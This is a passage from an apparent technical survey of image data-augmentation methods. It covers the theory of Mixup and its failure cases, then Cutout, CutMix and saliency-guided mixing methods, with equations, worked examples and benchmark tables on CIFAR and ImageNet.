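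$$\tilde{x}_i=\bar{x}+\bar\theta(x_i-\bar{x}),\qquad \tilde{y}_i=\bar{y}+\bar\theta(y_i-\bar{y})$$

$$L_{\text{Mixup}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i),\;\tilde{y}_i+\varepsilon_i\big)$$

The modified data are the originals pulled towards their averages, and the noise terms $\delta_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ average to zero. At α = 1, $\bar\theta$ is 0.75. With ten equally common classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775 and each of the others gets 0.025. At α = 0.2, $\bar\theta$ is about 0.9 and the correct class gets 0.91. This label smoothing discourages extreme confidence in a way that the expansion around the original images does not capture.

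Label smoothing cannot fully explain why Mixup works, though. In the 2017 ablation on CIFAR-10, it gave only a small part of Mixup's gain, whether used alone or combined with averaged images. Neither alternative links the noise in the labels to the noise in the images, whereas Mixup weights the two labels in the same proportions as the two images.

The link appears in the penalties that Carratino and colleagues derive from their own second-order expansion. For two classes, two of the penalties combine into

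$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\Big[p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f^\top\Sigma_{xx}\nabla f-2\,\nabla f^\top\Sigma_{xy}\Big]$$

evaluated at the modified images, where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance of the image noise and $\Sigma_{xy}$ is its covariance with the label noise. The first part penalizes sensitivity to the input. The second rewards sensitivity in directions that go along with a change of label. Mixup therefore flattens the network selectively, which independent noise in the images and labels would not do.

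### A logistic model whose slope Mixup changes

Hanselle and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. It has one input, two classes and eight training points:

| Input | Points labelled 0 | Points labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The model predicts class 1 with probability $\sigma(b+wx)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. ERM matches the observed frequencies of class 1, which are 1/4 at $x=-1$ and 3/4 at $x=1$, so $b=0$ and $\sigma(w)=3/4$. The slope is therefore $w=\log 3\approx 1.099$.

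Now apply Mixup with α = 1. Half of all pairs have equal inputs. Their blends stay at −1 or 1, where the predictions are already right on average, so they contribute nothing to the gradient at this slope. The other half combine −1 with 1. Their blended input $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the average label rises in a straight line:

$$t(u)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{u}{4}$$

The model's prediction, $\sigma(u\log 3)$, matches this line only at $u=-1$, 0 and 1. At $u=0.5$, the model predicts 0.634 but the average label is 0.625, and at $u=-0.5$, it predicts 0.366 but the average label is 0.375. The gradient of the loss with respect to the slope is $u$ times (prediction − average label), which is about +0.0045 in both cases. The gradient is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 except at zero, so Mixup lowers the slope, and log 3 cannot minimize the Mixup loss.

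Solving numerically for the Mixup minimizer gives a slope of about 1.087, which lowers the prediction at $x=1$ only slightly, from 75.0% to 74.8%. The example proves that Mixup and ERM can have different minimizers even for a linear classifier. The shift is towards less extreme predictions, as expected from the expansion.

### When Mixup still fits the training images

With other data, the disagreement can be large enough to make the model misclassify training examples. Chidambaram and colleagues derive the classifier that minimizes the Mixup loss, assuming a model flexible enough to represent it. The probability it assigns to a class at any point is that class's average share in the blends near that point.

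In a simple example where Mixup fails, three points lie on a line, with 0 and 2 in class A and 1 in class B. When α is large, λ is almost always close to one half, so blends of 0 and 2 fall near 1 but are labeled A. Two of the nine ordered pairs produce such blends, while only one, the middle point paired with itself, produces a point there labeled B. In the limit of large α, the best continuous classifier therefore gives the middle point a two-thirds probability of belonging to A.

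A two-layer network with 512 hidden units gave the middle point a probability for A of 0.16 at α = 1, 0.60 at α = 32 and 0.65 at α = 128, so it misclassified the point at both larger settings. Chidambaram and colleagues also construct datasets on which Mixup fails at α = 1.

They also prove that this cannot happen if no training point lies on the line segment between a point of another class and any other training point. The best classifier for the Mixup loss then labels every training point correctly and is continuous at each one. Images have thousands of pixel values, so such exact alignments should be rare. When trained with Mixup on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 came within one percentage point of ERM's accuracy on the original training images, even at α = 1024, where nearly every blend is an equal average.

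The theorem describes the ideal minimizer, which a real network may lack the capacity or training time to reach, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the underfitting that large α caused on ImageNet. Fitting the training images also doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new ones.

### Manifold intrusion

A blend's label can conflict with the labels of real images even if the blend never matches a training image. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all pixel combinations, and researchers call the part that belongs to one class its manifold. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019) call it manifold intrusion when a blend lands on the manifold of a class that its label doesn't include. For example, a handwritten 3 blended with a 6 might look like an 8, but its label gives no probability to 8.

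Liu and colleagues treat this as one form of label noise. Let $g_k(x)$ be the true probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$. The total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, compares a blend's true class probabilities with its assigned label. It is at least

$$\frac12\,\max_k\Big|g_k(\tilde{x})-\big[\lambda g_k(x)+(1-\lambda)g_k(x')\big]\Big|$$

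Mixed labels match the true class probabilities for every blend only if those probabilities change linearly between images, which is very unlikely for photographs. Intrusion is the worst case because the assigned label leaves out the correct class. The error is milder when a blend looks entirely like a cat but its label is only 60% cat.

The same problem exists in regression. Hanselle and colleagues use the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the curve $y=x^2$ fits perfectly. Blending the outer points equally gives (0, 1), but the real point at $x=0$ has the label 0. Training on such blends moves a model of the form $b+wx^2$ away from the perfect fit.

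Manifold intrusion explains why Mixup can hurt performance and why blending similar-looking classes might be riskier, but not why Mixup usually helps. It also offers no simple way to choose α, because how often intrusion occurs depends on the dataset.

### Over-long training

If Mixup creates wrong labels, a network may eventually learn them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, far longer than usual, without crops or flips. With Mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, even though the training loss continued to improve. ERM showed no such decline. A ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 also got worse with prolonged Mixup training.

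Liu and colleagues repeated the test with crops and flips on 10% of each training set for up to 7,000 epochs. Test error still fell and then rose, but on CIFAR-10 it began rising much later than without crops and flips. This helps to reconcile the finding with the 2017 ImageNet results, where going from 90 to 200 epochs helped Mixup. ImageNet is much larger, and those training runs included crops and flips and were short by comparison.

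Their explanation comes from a simpler regression model, in which fixed functions turn each input into features and training adjusts only the weights on them. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that correct labels would produce and $\theta^{\text{noise}}$ the shift caused by Mixup's label errors. For a single direction that the model learns at rate $k$, the weight after training time $t$ is

$$\theta_t=\theta^*+(\theta_0-\theta^*)e^{-kt}+(1-e^{-kt})\,\theta^{\text{noise}}$$

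Suppose the correct weight is 10, training starts at 0, and label errors add 1 to the weight that training approaches. The weight passes 10 as it rises towards 11, so stopping at the right time gives a better model than training to the end. If the errors subtracted 1 instead, the weight would rise towards 9 without passing 10. Whether test error rises therefore depends on the combined effect of the label errors across all the directions.

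Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a regression analysis may not fully explain classification. But the analysis fits the timing they observed, and the behavior it describes resembles how networks learn clean patterns before memorizing random labels.

### Learning rare features

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, question whether Mixup helps mainly by encouraging linear behaviour between training examples. They used different mixing coefficients for the images and the labels, so that the labels no longer matched the blends, and got performance similar to standard Mixup. This result is hard to explain by linearity alone.

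An alternative explanation concerns which features the network learns. It uses a mathematical model in which each example contains noise and a feature that identifies its class. Some features are common and others appear in only a small fraction of the data, as if most pictures in a cat class showed a face and a few showed only a tail.

With standard training, a network learns the common features but not the rare ones, so it does poorly on new examples that contain only a rare feature. With Mixup, the network also sees rare features blended with common ones and learns both. The benefit arises mostly early in training, which led Zou and colleagues to propose switching Mixup off partway through. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that prolonged Mixup brings risks without much further benefit.

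The proof applies to a simplified network and artificial data, and it is hard to say what counts as a rare feature in ImageNet. Still, this account explains why mixing can change what a network recognizes as well as how sharply it responds, which the penalty-based accounts don't address directly.

### Do the explanations predict gains under distribution shift?

Carratino and colleagues' theory implies that if Mixup trains a network on shrunken images, test images should be shrunk in the same way and the output rescaled to match. This can be checked on both clean and shifted images, and they tried it with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at α = 0.5.

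| Test images | Standard Mixup accuracy (%) | With test-time rescaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 47.6 | 47.2 |

The first three gains are very small but in the predicted direction. On corrupted images, rescaling reduced accuracy, and on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C the reduction grew with the severity of the corruption. Carratino and colleagues state that their analysis covers only test data from the training distribution. A corrupted image may have a different average brightness or contrast, so a correction calculated from clean training images may not suit it.

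The gradient penalty gives some reason to expect corruption robustness, since a network that responds less sharply to its input should tolerate small changes better. But $R_2$ measures sensitivity along the differences between training images, which are mostly broad patterns of light and colour, so the penalty should be weaker for fine pixel noise. A Gaussian vicinity penalizes all directions equally in the linear case, so it might protect better against noise if its strength is well chosen.

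Hanselle and colleagues compared methods by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measuring its error on 19 types of corruption at medium severity. The result depended on which images they used to choose each method's strength.

| Images used for tuning | ERM error (%) | Gaussian vicinity error (%) | Mixup error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 25.1 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Other groups of corruptions | 25.1 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
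| The same group of corruptions | 25.1 | 20.9 | 21.8 |

Mixup also helped on corrupted images, reducing corruption error by about two points without any tuning on them. Its advantage over plain noise nearly disappeared once the noise strength was well chosen, and noise did better than Mixup when tuning used the same kinds of corruption as the test. Training on small worst-case changes to each image, which reduces sensitivity directly rather than through blends, did better than both, with 19.5% error after tuning on clean images.

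The rare-feature account could also predict gains under distribution shift, because a network that has learned several features of a class can still use the others when a corruption destroys one. This requires the rare features to survive the corruption, which the theory of Zou and colleagues doesn't address. If fine texture is one of those features, noise would destroy it too.

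## Cutout and CutMix: removing and replacing image regions

Mixup changes every pixel of an image, while Cutout and CutMix change only one rectangle. Cutout blanks the rectangle and keeps the label, whereas CutMix fills it with a piece of another training image and mixes the labels. Both are meant to stop a network from relying on the most distinctive part of an object. If the rectangle hides a dog's head, the network has to recognize the dog by its legs or body.

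### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, set a square of each training image to zero, at a new random position in every epoch, and leave test images unmasked. They first shift the pixel values so that the dataset's average is zero, which makes the square a flat patch of average colour.

Cutout resembles dropout applied to the input, except that it removes a whole block of pixels. If dropout removes a single pixel, its neighbours still carry nearly the same information. Removing a block hides part of the object, and later layers can recover that part only from context.

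DeVries and Taylor originally aimed the mask at the regions that had activated the network most strongly in the previous epoch, which often hid heads, legs or wheels. Randomly placed squares worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting.

The square's centre can fall anywhere in the image, so part of the square often lies outside the border. On a 32×32 image, a 16×16 square covers 25% of the pixels when it fits entirely inside, about 19% on average, and only 6% when centred on a corner. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good results. They explain it by the network's need for examples in which most of the picture is visible. Keeping the square inside the image but applying it only half the time worked about as well.

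The size of the removed region mattered more than its shape. Accuracy rose with size up to a point and then fell, eventually below the baseline. The best squares were 16×16 pixels on CIFAR-10 but 8×8 on CIFAR-100, perhaps because telling apart similar classes, such as maples and oaks, depends on small details. The errors below are averages of five runs. Training included crops and flips except on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, each 96×96 pixels.

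| Dataset | Network | Square | Error without Cutout (%) | Error with Cutout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 16×16 | 4.72 | 3.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 16×16 | 3.87 | 3.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 8×8 | 22.46 | 21.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 8×8 | 18.80 | 18.41 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-16-8 | 20×20 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| STL-10 | WideResNet-16-8 | 32×32 | 14.21 | 12.74 |

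DeVries and Taylor also compared the activations of two ResNet-18s, one trained with Cutout and one without, on the CIFAR-10 test images. The Cutout network had stronger activations in its early layers and more large ones in its deeper layers, which they take as a sign that it uses a wider variety of features. This is only indirect evidence, because the size of an activation doesn't show which part of the image caused it.

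### How CutMix builds an image and its label

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Cutout wastes training pixels. They fill the hole with the same region of another image:

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 0 at each pixel inside the box and 1 at each pixel outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For images of width $W$ and height $H$, each training step goes as follows.

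1. Draw λ from Beta(α, α), as in Mixup. Yun and colleagues use α = 1.
2. Draw the centre of the box uniformly from the whole image.
3. Give the box width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so that its area is a share 1 − λ of the image.
4. Clip the box at the image border and copy that region from the second image into the first.
5. Recalculate λ from the area actually pasted, and mix the labels with the new value.

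When CutMix pastes part of a dog picture into a 224×224 cat picture with λ = 0.75, each side of the box is √0.25 = 0.5 times the image's side. The box is therefore 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the image. If it fits inside the border, the label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. If its centre is only 28 pixels from the left edge, a strip 28 pixels wide falls outside, so the pasted piece is 84×112 pixels, or 18.75% of the image, and the label becomes 0.8125 cat and 0.1875 dog. If the centre is on a corner of the image, only a 56×56 piece remains and the label is 6.25% dog.

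The formula for the box omits steps 4 and 5, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix includes both. According to a comment in MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.cutmix.cutmix*, the correction of λ comes from the original implementation. The image-classification library MMPretrain applies this correction by default. Without it, the labels would overstate the pasted image's share whenever the box crossed the border.

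Clipping also makes CutMix milder than the distribution of λ suggests. With λ uniform, the pasted piece would cover half of the image on average if it always fitted, but clipping reduces this to about 32%. The training commands in *Official Pytorch implementation of CutMix regularizer* (2019) weaken it further on CIFAR-100 by applying CutMix with probability 0.5, compared with 1 on ImageNet.

### Accuracy on clean images

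Yun and colleagues trained ImageNet networks for 300 epochs, using a 112×112 square for Cutout and α = 1 for Mixup and CutMix. PyramidNet-200, a large network, was among the best on CIFAR at the time.

| Dataset and network | Baseline error (%) | Cutout error (%) | Mixup error (%) | CutMix error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.68 | 22.93 | 22.58 | 21.40 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 21.87 | 20.72 | 20.52 | 20.17 |
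| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | 16.45 | 16.53 | 15.63 | 14.47 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-200 | 3.85 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.88 |

CutMix had the lowest error in every row. It lowered ResNet-50's error by 2.3 points, slightly more than switching to ResNet-152 did, which has over twice as many parameters and an error of 21.69%.

These are the lowest errors reached at any point in training, and the best epoch was chosen using the same images, so all of them are somewhat optimistic. This probably doesn't exaggerate the gain over the baseline. The baseline began to overfit around epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped, so comparing the final epochs would likely have favoured CutMix even more.

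CutMix's lead over the other two methods is less certain. Cutout may not have helped on CIFAR-100 because its square was 16×16, whereas DeVries and Taylor had found 8×8 best there. The lead over Mixup was 1.2 points on ResNet-50 but less than 0.4 on ResNet-101. Park, Yun and Chun (2022), two of whom had worked on CutMix, also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*. Their errors were 24.3% without mixing, 22.2% with Mixup at α = 0.8 and 22.0% with CutMix, so both methods again reduced error by more than two points but were nearly tied.

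### Which parts of CutMix matter

Yun and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100 and averaging three runs.

| Variant | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45 |
| CutMix | 14.47 |
| Box always 16×16 pixels | 14.97 |
| Box centres concentrated near the middle of the image | 15.95 |
| Label of the larger part only | 15.89 |
| Label always half and half | 15.17 |
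| CutMix applied more and more often as training goes on | 14.72 |

Varying the box size helped by half a point, but the box's position mattered more. Objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so boxes concentrated there may keep hiding the same parts of the object and rarely replace its surroundings.

When each mixed image kept only the stronger image's label, Mixup lost its entire gain on CIFAR-10, but CutMix kept over a quarter of its gain on CIFAR-100. A CutMix image still contains undisturbed pieces of the labelled object, so it can work partly as Cutout does. Weighting the two labels equally kept about two thirds of CutMix's gain, even though equal weights are badly wrong when the pasted box is small. Naming both classes therefore seems to account for more of the benefit than getting their proportions right.

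Softer labels alone don't explain the result either. Label smoothing had an error of 16.73% by itself and 15.61% with Cutout, still more than a percentage point above CutMix. CutMix beat the baseline at every value of α from 0.1 to 4 and did best at 1.

### Finding objects in an image

If CutMix makes a network use more of each object, the network should be better at showing where the object is. Yun and colleagues tested this with weakly supervised localization, in which a classifier trained only on class labels has to locate objects. Class activation mapping (CAM) produces a heat map of the regions that support a class. The predicted location is the smallest box around the largest region above a chosen threshold. A prediction counted as correct if the class was right and the predicted and true boxes overlapped on more than half of the total area they covered.

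With ResNet-50, accuracy on a dataset of 200 bird species was 49.4% for the baseline, 49.3% with Mixup, 52.8% with Cutout and 54.8% with CutMix. The corresponding ImageNet scores were 46.3%, 45.8%, 46.7% and 47.3%. CutMix's gain on ImageNet is doubtful because the project's code page lists its score as 46.25% instead of 47.25%, which would leave no gain over the baseline.

A fairer test removed the improvement on birds too. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), three of whom had worked on CutMix, described it in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. They pointed out that the usual score combines classification with localization, so a better classifier scores higher even if its boxes are no better. A fixed threshold can also favour one method, because the best threshold depends on the data and the network. They therefore scored localization alone at each method's best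 threshold, and tuned every method on the same small set of images with known object positions.

Under these rules, none of the five newer methods tested was much better than plain CAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the scores, averaged over three network designs. CutMix scored 62.2 and CAM 62.4 on ImageNet, while on the birds CutMix scored 60.8 and CAM 61.1. For ResNet on the birds, where CutMix had seemed to gain more than five points, CutMix scored 62.8 and CAM 63.0.

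Yun and colleagues used their ImageNet networks as the starting point for two object detectors, which they trained further on Pascal VOC, a dataset with marked object positions. The results, which don't depend on heat maps, are scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| ImageNet training | SSD detector | Faster R-CNN detector |
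|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| Mixup | 76.6 | 73.9 |
| Cutout | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| CutMix | 77.6 | 76.7 |

Both detectors gained about one point when they started from a classifier trained with CutMix. Starting from a Mixup classifier lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 1.7 points, even though Mixup had improved classification. An image-captioning network also did better when it started from the CutMix classifier. Training with CutMix may therefore produce features that are more useful for other tasks, although the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs.

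### Occlusion and the claim about corruptions

Yun and colleagues tested robustness to occlusion by setting part of each ImageNet validation image to zero, either a central square or everything outside it, and varying the square's size from nothing to the whole image. Training with Cutout or CutMix reduced errors substantially, while Mixup reduced them only slightly. CutMix nearly matched Cutout even though its training images had no blanked regions, so its benefit doesn't come just from exposure to blank squares.

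The CutMix paper also tested networks on images made by combining two validation images, counting how often they predicted a class that belonged to neither. Training with Mixup or CutMix made these errors less common, while Cutout hardly changed their frequency. CutMix helped even on images averaged as in Mixup, which the network had not seen in training.

*RandoMix* (2022) found that, with a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, cut-and-paste methods, including CutMix, did better than averaging methods such as Mixup on images with blanked blocks but worse on noisy ones. The weakness on noisy images makes sense because cutting leaves the fine detail of both images intact, so training does little to reduce the network's reliance on it.

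Blank rectangles are also a narrow kind of occlusion, because a real obstacle, such as a fence in front of a dog, has its own textures and edges. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) therefore distinguishes real from synthetic occlusion. It also treats the idea that Mixup and CutMix help by teaching networks about object parts as a hypothesis to test.

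The abstract of the CutMix paper claims better robustness to "input corruptions". The main text tests occlusion, in-between images and a simple adversarial attack, but not ImageNet-C or any similar set of noise, blur and weather effects. These tests therefore don't show corruption robustness in the usual sense. The AugMix paper found CutMix slightly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C.

### Cutting compared with averaging

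Park and colleagues extend the expansion of the Mixup loss to any method that combines two images with a mask. The term that shrinks predictions is the same for all of them. The penalty on input gradients depends on the mask through one coefficient for each pair of pixels $u$ and $v$:

$$R_2=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_{u,v}a_{uv}\,\partial_u f\,\partial_v f\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r_u-x_{iu})(r_v-x_{iv})\big],\qquad a_{uv}=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-M_u)(1-M_v)\big]$$

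Here $\partial_u f$ is the score's sensitivity to pixel $u$, and $r$ is a random training image. The coefficient $a_{uv}$ measures how strongly the method replaces both pixels at once. It is $(1-\lambda)^2$ for every pair of pixels in Mixup, and the probability that the box covers both pixels in CutMix.

With λ = 0.75 on a 224×224 image, Mixup's coefficient is 0.0625 for every pair of pixels, regardless of distance. If the CutMix box always lies inside the border, CutMix's coefficient, averaged over positions, is about 0.25 for neighbouring pixels. For pixels in the same row, it falls to about 0.17 when they are 56 apart and to 0 when they are at least 112 apart, because no box can cover both. The coefficients of the two methods have the same sum over all pairs, but CutMix concentrates the penalty on nearby pixels.

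Park and colleagues measured the gradients of networks trained on 64×64 ImageNet pictures and found that, as expected, CutMix kept the products of nearby pixels' gradients small. They then predicted that CutMix would do better when short-range detail matters and Mixup when long-range structure does. To test this, they trained on a 100-class version of ImageNet with two crop sizes. With large crops, which cover 80–100% of the picture and make objects small after resizing, CutMix reached 64.4% accuracy and Mixup 58.3%. With small crops of 25–40%, which make objects large, Mixup was slightly ahead, at 67.7% to CutMix's 67.0%.

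The first result is clear, but the second difference is small enough to be due to chance. Also, small crops already remove much of the object, so CutMix may add less regardless of how far apart the important pixels are.

The expansion is less convincing for CutMix than for Mixup, because it is meant for small changes and CutMix replaces every pixel in the box. Park and colleagues checked the approximation only on a logistic regression with two inputs per example, which is much simpler data than photographs.

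### Alternating CutMix with Mixup

If Mixup and CutMix suit different data, using both is a reasonable compromise. Choosing between them at random averages their coefficients, so nearby pixels still get the larger penalty but distant ones also get some. In Park and colleagues' ImageNet test, choosing at random reached 78.1% accuracy, practically the same as CutMix alone at 78.0%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 78.7% to 79.3%. Their own hybrid, HMix, pastes a smaller box and averages the two images outside it, and it reached 78.4% on ImageNet.

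Vision transformers are now usually trained with CutMix in this alternating form, as in the 2026 recipes that also use Mixup. Those recipes include several other augmentations, so it is hard to tell how much of a transformer's accuracy comes from CutMix. Alternation doesn't help every network, and in the *TreemapMix* experiments on ImageNet, it hurt the smallest transformer even after longer training.

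### Learning rare features from patches

*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) explains the two methods by what the network learns, much as the rare-feature theory does for Mixup. In its model, an image consists of a few patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak background noise. Features can be common, rare or extremely rare. The network has two layers and only two neurons.

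Early in training, such a network learns common features fastest, then strong noise, rare features, background noise and finally extremely rare features. This order determines what the network can learn with each method.

- With ordinary training, the network learns the common features. It then fits the remaining images by memorizing their strong noise, after which the loss is so small that it never learns the rarer features.
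- Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise, so the network has to use the rare features. It can't remove all the background patches at once, so the network memorizes those before it learns the extremely rare features.
- CutMix learns all three kinds. A patch changes the label by the same amount whatever it contains, so a network that gets its whole score from one patch will be wrong on many of the mixed images. The loss is lowest when every patch contributes equally.

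According to the theorems, the trained network guesses at random on images whose features it hasn't learned. If 80% of images have common features, 15% have rare ones and 5% have extremely rare ones, ordinary training should reach 90% accuracy, Cutout 97.5% and CutMix nearly 100%. Oh and Yun simulated data with these frequencies, and each method learned the kinds of features that the theory predicts.

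In this model, the benefit of CutMix appears late in training, whereas Mixup's appears early in the similar model of Zou and colleagues. Stopping the mixing partway through training might therefore suit Mixup better than CutMix. But neither model closely resembles a real network, and real objects often spread over many patches.

Oh and Yun acknowledge that treating patches equally also has a drawback, because the network learns from noise as readily as from features. For example, the box may copy only grass from a photograph of a dog, but the label still gives the dog class a weight equal to the box's share of the image area. They suggest that methods that account for each region's content could reduce this problem.

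## Choosing the pasted region by saliency

CutMix weights its labels by area, so a pasted box counts towards the class of its source image even if it contains only background. *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) argues that such labels encourage a network to learn background as a feature of that class. Most of the methods below are designed to avoid this by analysing the images before mixing them, while TransMix corrects the label afterwards.

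### What a saliency map measures

A saliency map gives each part of an image a score for how much it matters. One way to get the scores is to run the classifier on the image and differentiate its loss with respect to the pixels:

$$s_u=\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{u,c}}\right)^2}$$

Here $c$ runs over the three colour channels of pixel $u$. A high score means that a small change to that pixel would change the loss a lot. Computing the map takes an extra forward and backward pass through the network.

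Vision transformers provide a saliency map with less computation, because they already compute attention weights when they process an image. They split the image into patches, and the weights determine how much each patch contributes to the summary from which the network predicts the class.

A third option is to use a separate detector to find regions that stand out from their surroundings. Many such detectors need neither labels nor a trained classifier, but the regions they find may not contain the labelled object. In an image labelled "dog", for example, a red bucket could easily score higher than the brown dog next to it.

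### Pasting the most salient patch

SaliencyMix uses a saliency detector to find the most salient pixel in the source image, then cuts a patch around it and pastes the patch at the same position in the target image. As in CutMix, the patch size is random and each image's label is weighted by the share of the mixed image it occupies.

Uddin and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing and placing the patch. Patches from the least salient part of the source gave much higher error, which supports their objection to pasting background. Pasting onto the target's most salient region worked less well than keeping the patch in the same position as in the source, perhaps because it covered the target's object too often.

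SaliencyMix beat CutMix by a wide margin only without the usual crops and flips, when ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100 was 34.4% with CutMix and 28.7% with SaliencyMix. With crops and flips, the errors were 19.4% and 19.3%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had 21.40% error with CutMix and 21.26% with SaliencyMix, a difference small enough to be chance. SaliencyMix added little training time. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 0.83 hours without mixing, 0.89 with CutMix and 0.91 with SaliencyMix.

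If background boxes were a serious problem, avoiding them should have helped more. *Adversarial AutoMixup* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2023) suggests one reason it didn't is that always taking the most salient region makes the mixed images less varied. A random box sometimes shows a dog's legs, while a patch around the most salient pixel may show its head every time, which would weaken CutMix's intended effect.

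### Optimizing the mask and moving image parts

Puzzle Mix, which Kim, Choo and Song introduced in 2020, looks for the mask that keeps as much saliency as possible from both images. It can also move parts of each image, so that two objects in the same place don't have to compete for it. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ rearrange the blocks of the two images, and let the mask $M$ give the first image's weight at each position. The mixed image is

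$$\tilde{x}=M\odot T_A(x_A)+(1-M)\odot T_B(x_B)$$

In simplified form, Puzzle Mix chooses the mask and the rearrangements to maximize

$$\sum_u\Big[M_u\,T_A(s_A)_u+(1-M_u)\,T_B(s_B)_u\Big]-R(M)-\xi\big[C(T_A)+C(T_B)\big]$$

The sum is the saliency that remains visible. $R$ penalizes ragged masks and abrupt changes between neighbouring blocks, and keeps the mask close to the intended mixing coefficient. $C$ penalizes moving blocks, more heavily over longer distances, and $\xi$ sets its weight.

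For example, suppose each image is divided into quarters. The cat image has saliency 0.7 at the top left and 0.1 in each other quarter, while the dog image has 0.6 at the top left, 0.2 at the top right and 0.1 in each lower quarter. If each image must supply two quarters and nothing can move, the best mask keeps 1.1 of the total saliency of 2. It takes the top left from the cat image, which removes the dog's head because it is in the same quarter. Swapping the dog image's top-left and bottom-right quarters first raises the saliency kept to 1.6, and both heads stay visible.

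Co-Mixup (2021) extends this to a whole batch. Each mixed image can combine more than two originals, and a further penalty discourages the mixed images from resembling one another. This addresses the loss of variety directly, but the optimization problem is larger.

Puzzle Mix and Co-Mixup both need to compute gradient saliency and solve an optimization problem before the normal training step. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, left both methods out of their combination of mixing methods because of this extra computation. In the results that Uddin and colleagues list, Puzzle Mix was only slightly more accurate than SaliencyMix. Its error with ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 21.24%, 0.02 points lower than SaliencyMix. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the errors were 16.23% for Puzzle Mix, 16.56% for SaliencyMix and 16.66% for CutMix.

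### Learning how to mix

Saliency is only a heuristic for predicting which mixed images will make good training examples. AutoMix (2022) replaces the fixed rule with a second network, the generator, which produces the mask. It trains both the generator and the classifier together to minimize the classification loss on the mixed images.

Qin and colleagues object that a generator can lower this loss by producing easy images. In their version, AdAutoMix, the generator instead tries to raise the classifier's loss. An unrestricted generator could do so by destroying the objects, so they add two constraints. With $f$ as the classifier and $\bar f$ as a slowly updated average of its past versions, the generator maximizes

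$$L(f)-\beta L(\bar f)+(1-\beta)\,S$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy on the mixed image and $S$ measures how similar its features are to those of the original images. A good mixed image is therefore hard for the current classifier but still recognizable to the averaged one. The generator compares the images' features through attention to produce one mask per image, and it mixes three images by default.

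Most of the improvement came from the constraints. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 reached 79.4% accuracy with the generator alone. Adding losses on the original images and on ordinary Mixup blends raised it to 80.0%, and adding the two constraints raised it to 81.6%. CutMix reached 79.5% in the same paper, so hard examples alone were no better than random boxes.

AutoMix and AdAutoMix both have to train the generator as well as the classifier. Islam and colleagues describe both as computationally heavy.

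### Correcting the label instead of the image

TransMix (2021) leaves the CutMix image alone and recalculates its label from a vision transformer's attention. If $a_p$ is the attention weight of patch $p$, with all weights summing to one, and $m_p$ is the share of that patch that comes from the first image, the new mixing coefficient is

$$\lambda=\sum_p a_p\,m_p$$

Suppose a box from a cat picture covers 20% of a dog picture. The label becomes 5% cat if the box contains only grass and gets 5% of the attention, but 40% cat if it contains the cat's face and gets 40%. The correction adds very little computation because the transformer already computes the attention, but it doesn't apply to ordinary convolutional networks. It may also be unreliable early in training, when the attention weights don't yet reflect the objects.

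### Clean accuracy and training length

Qin and colleagues compare most of these methods, though not Co-Mixup or TransMix. The figures are accuracies in percent. Swin-T is a small vision transformer.

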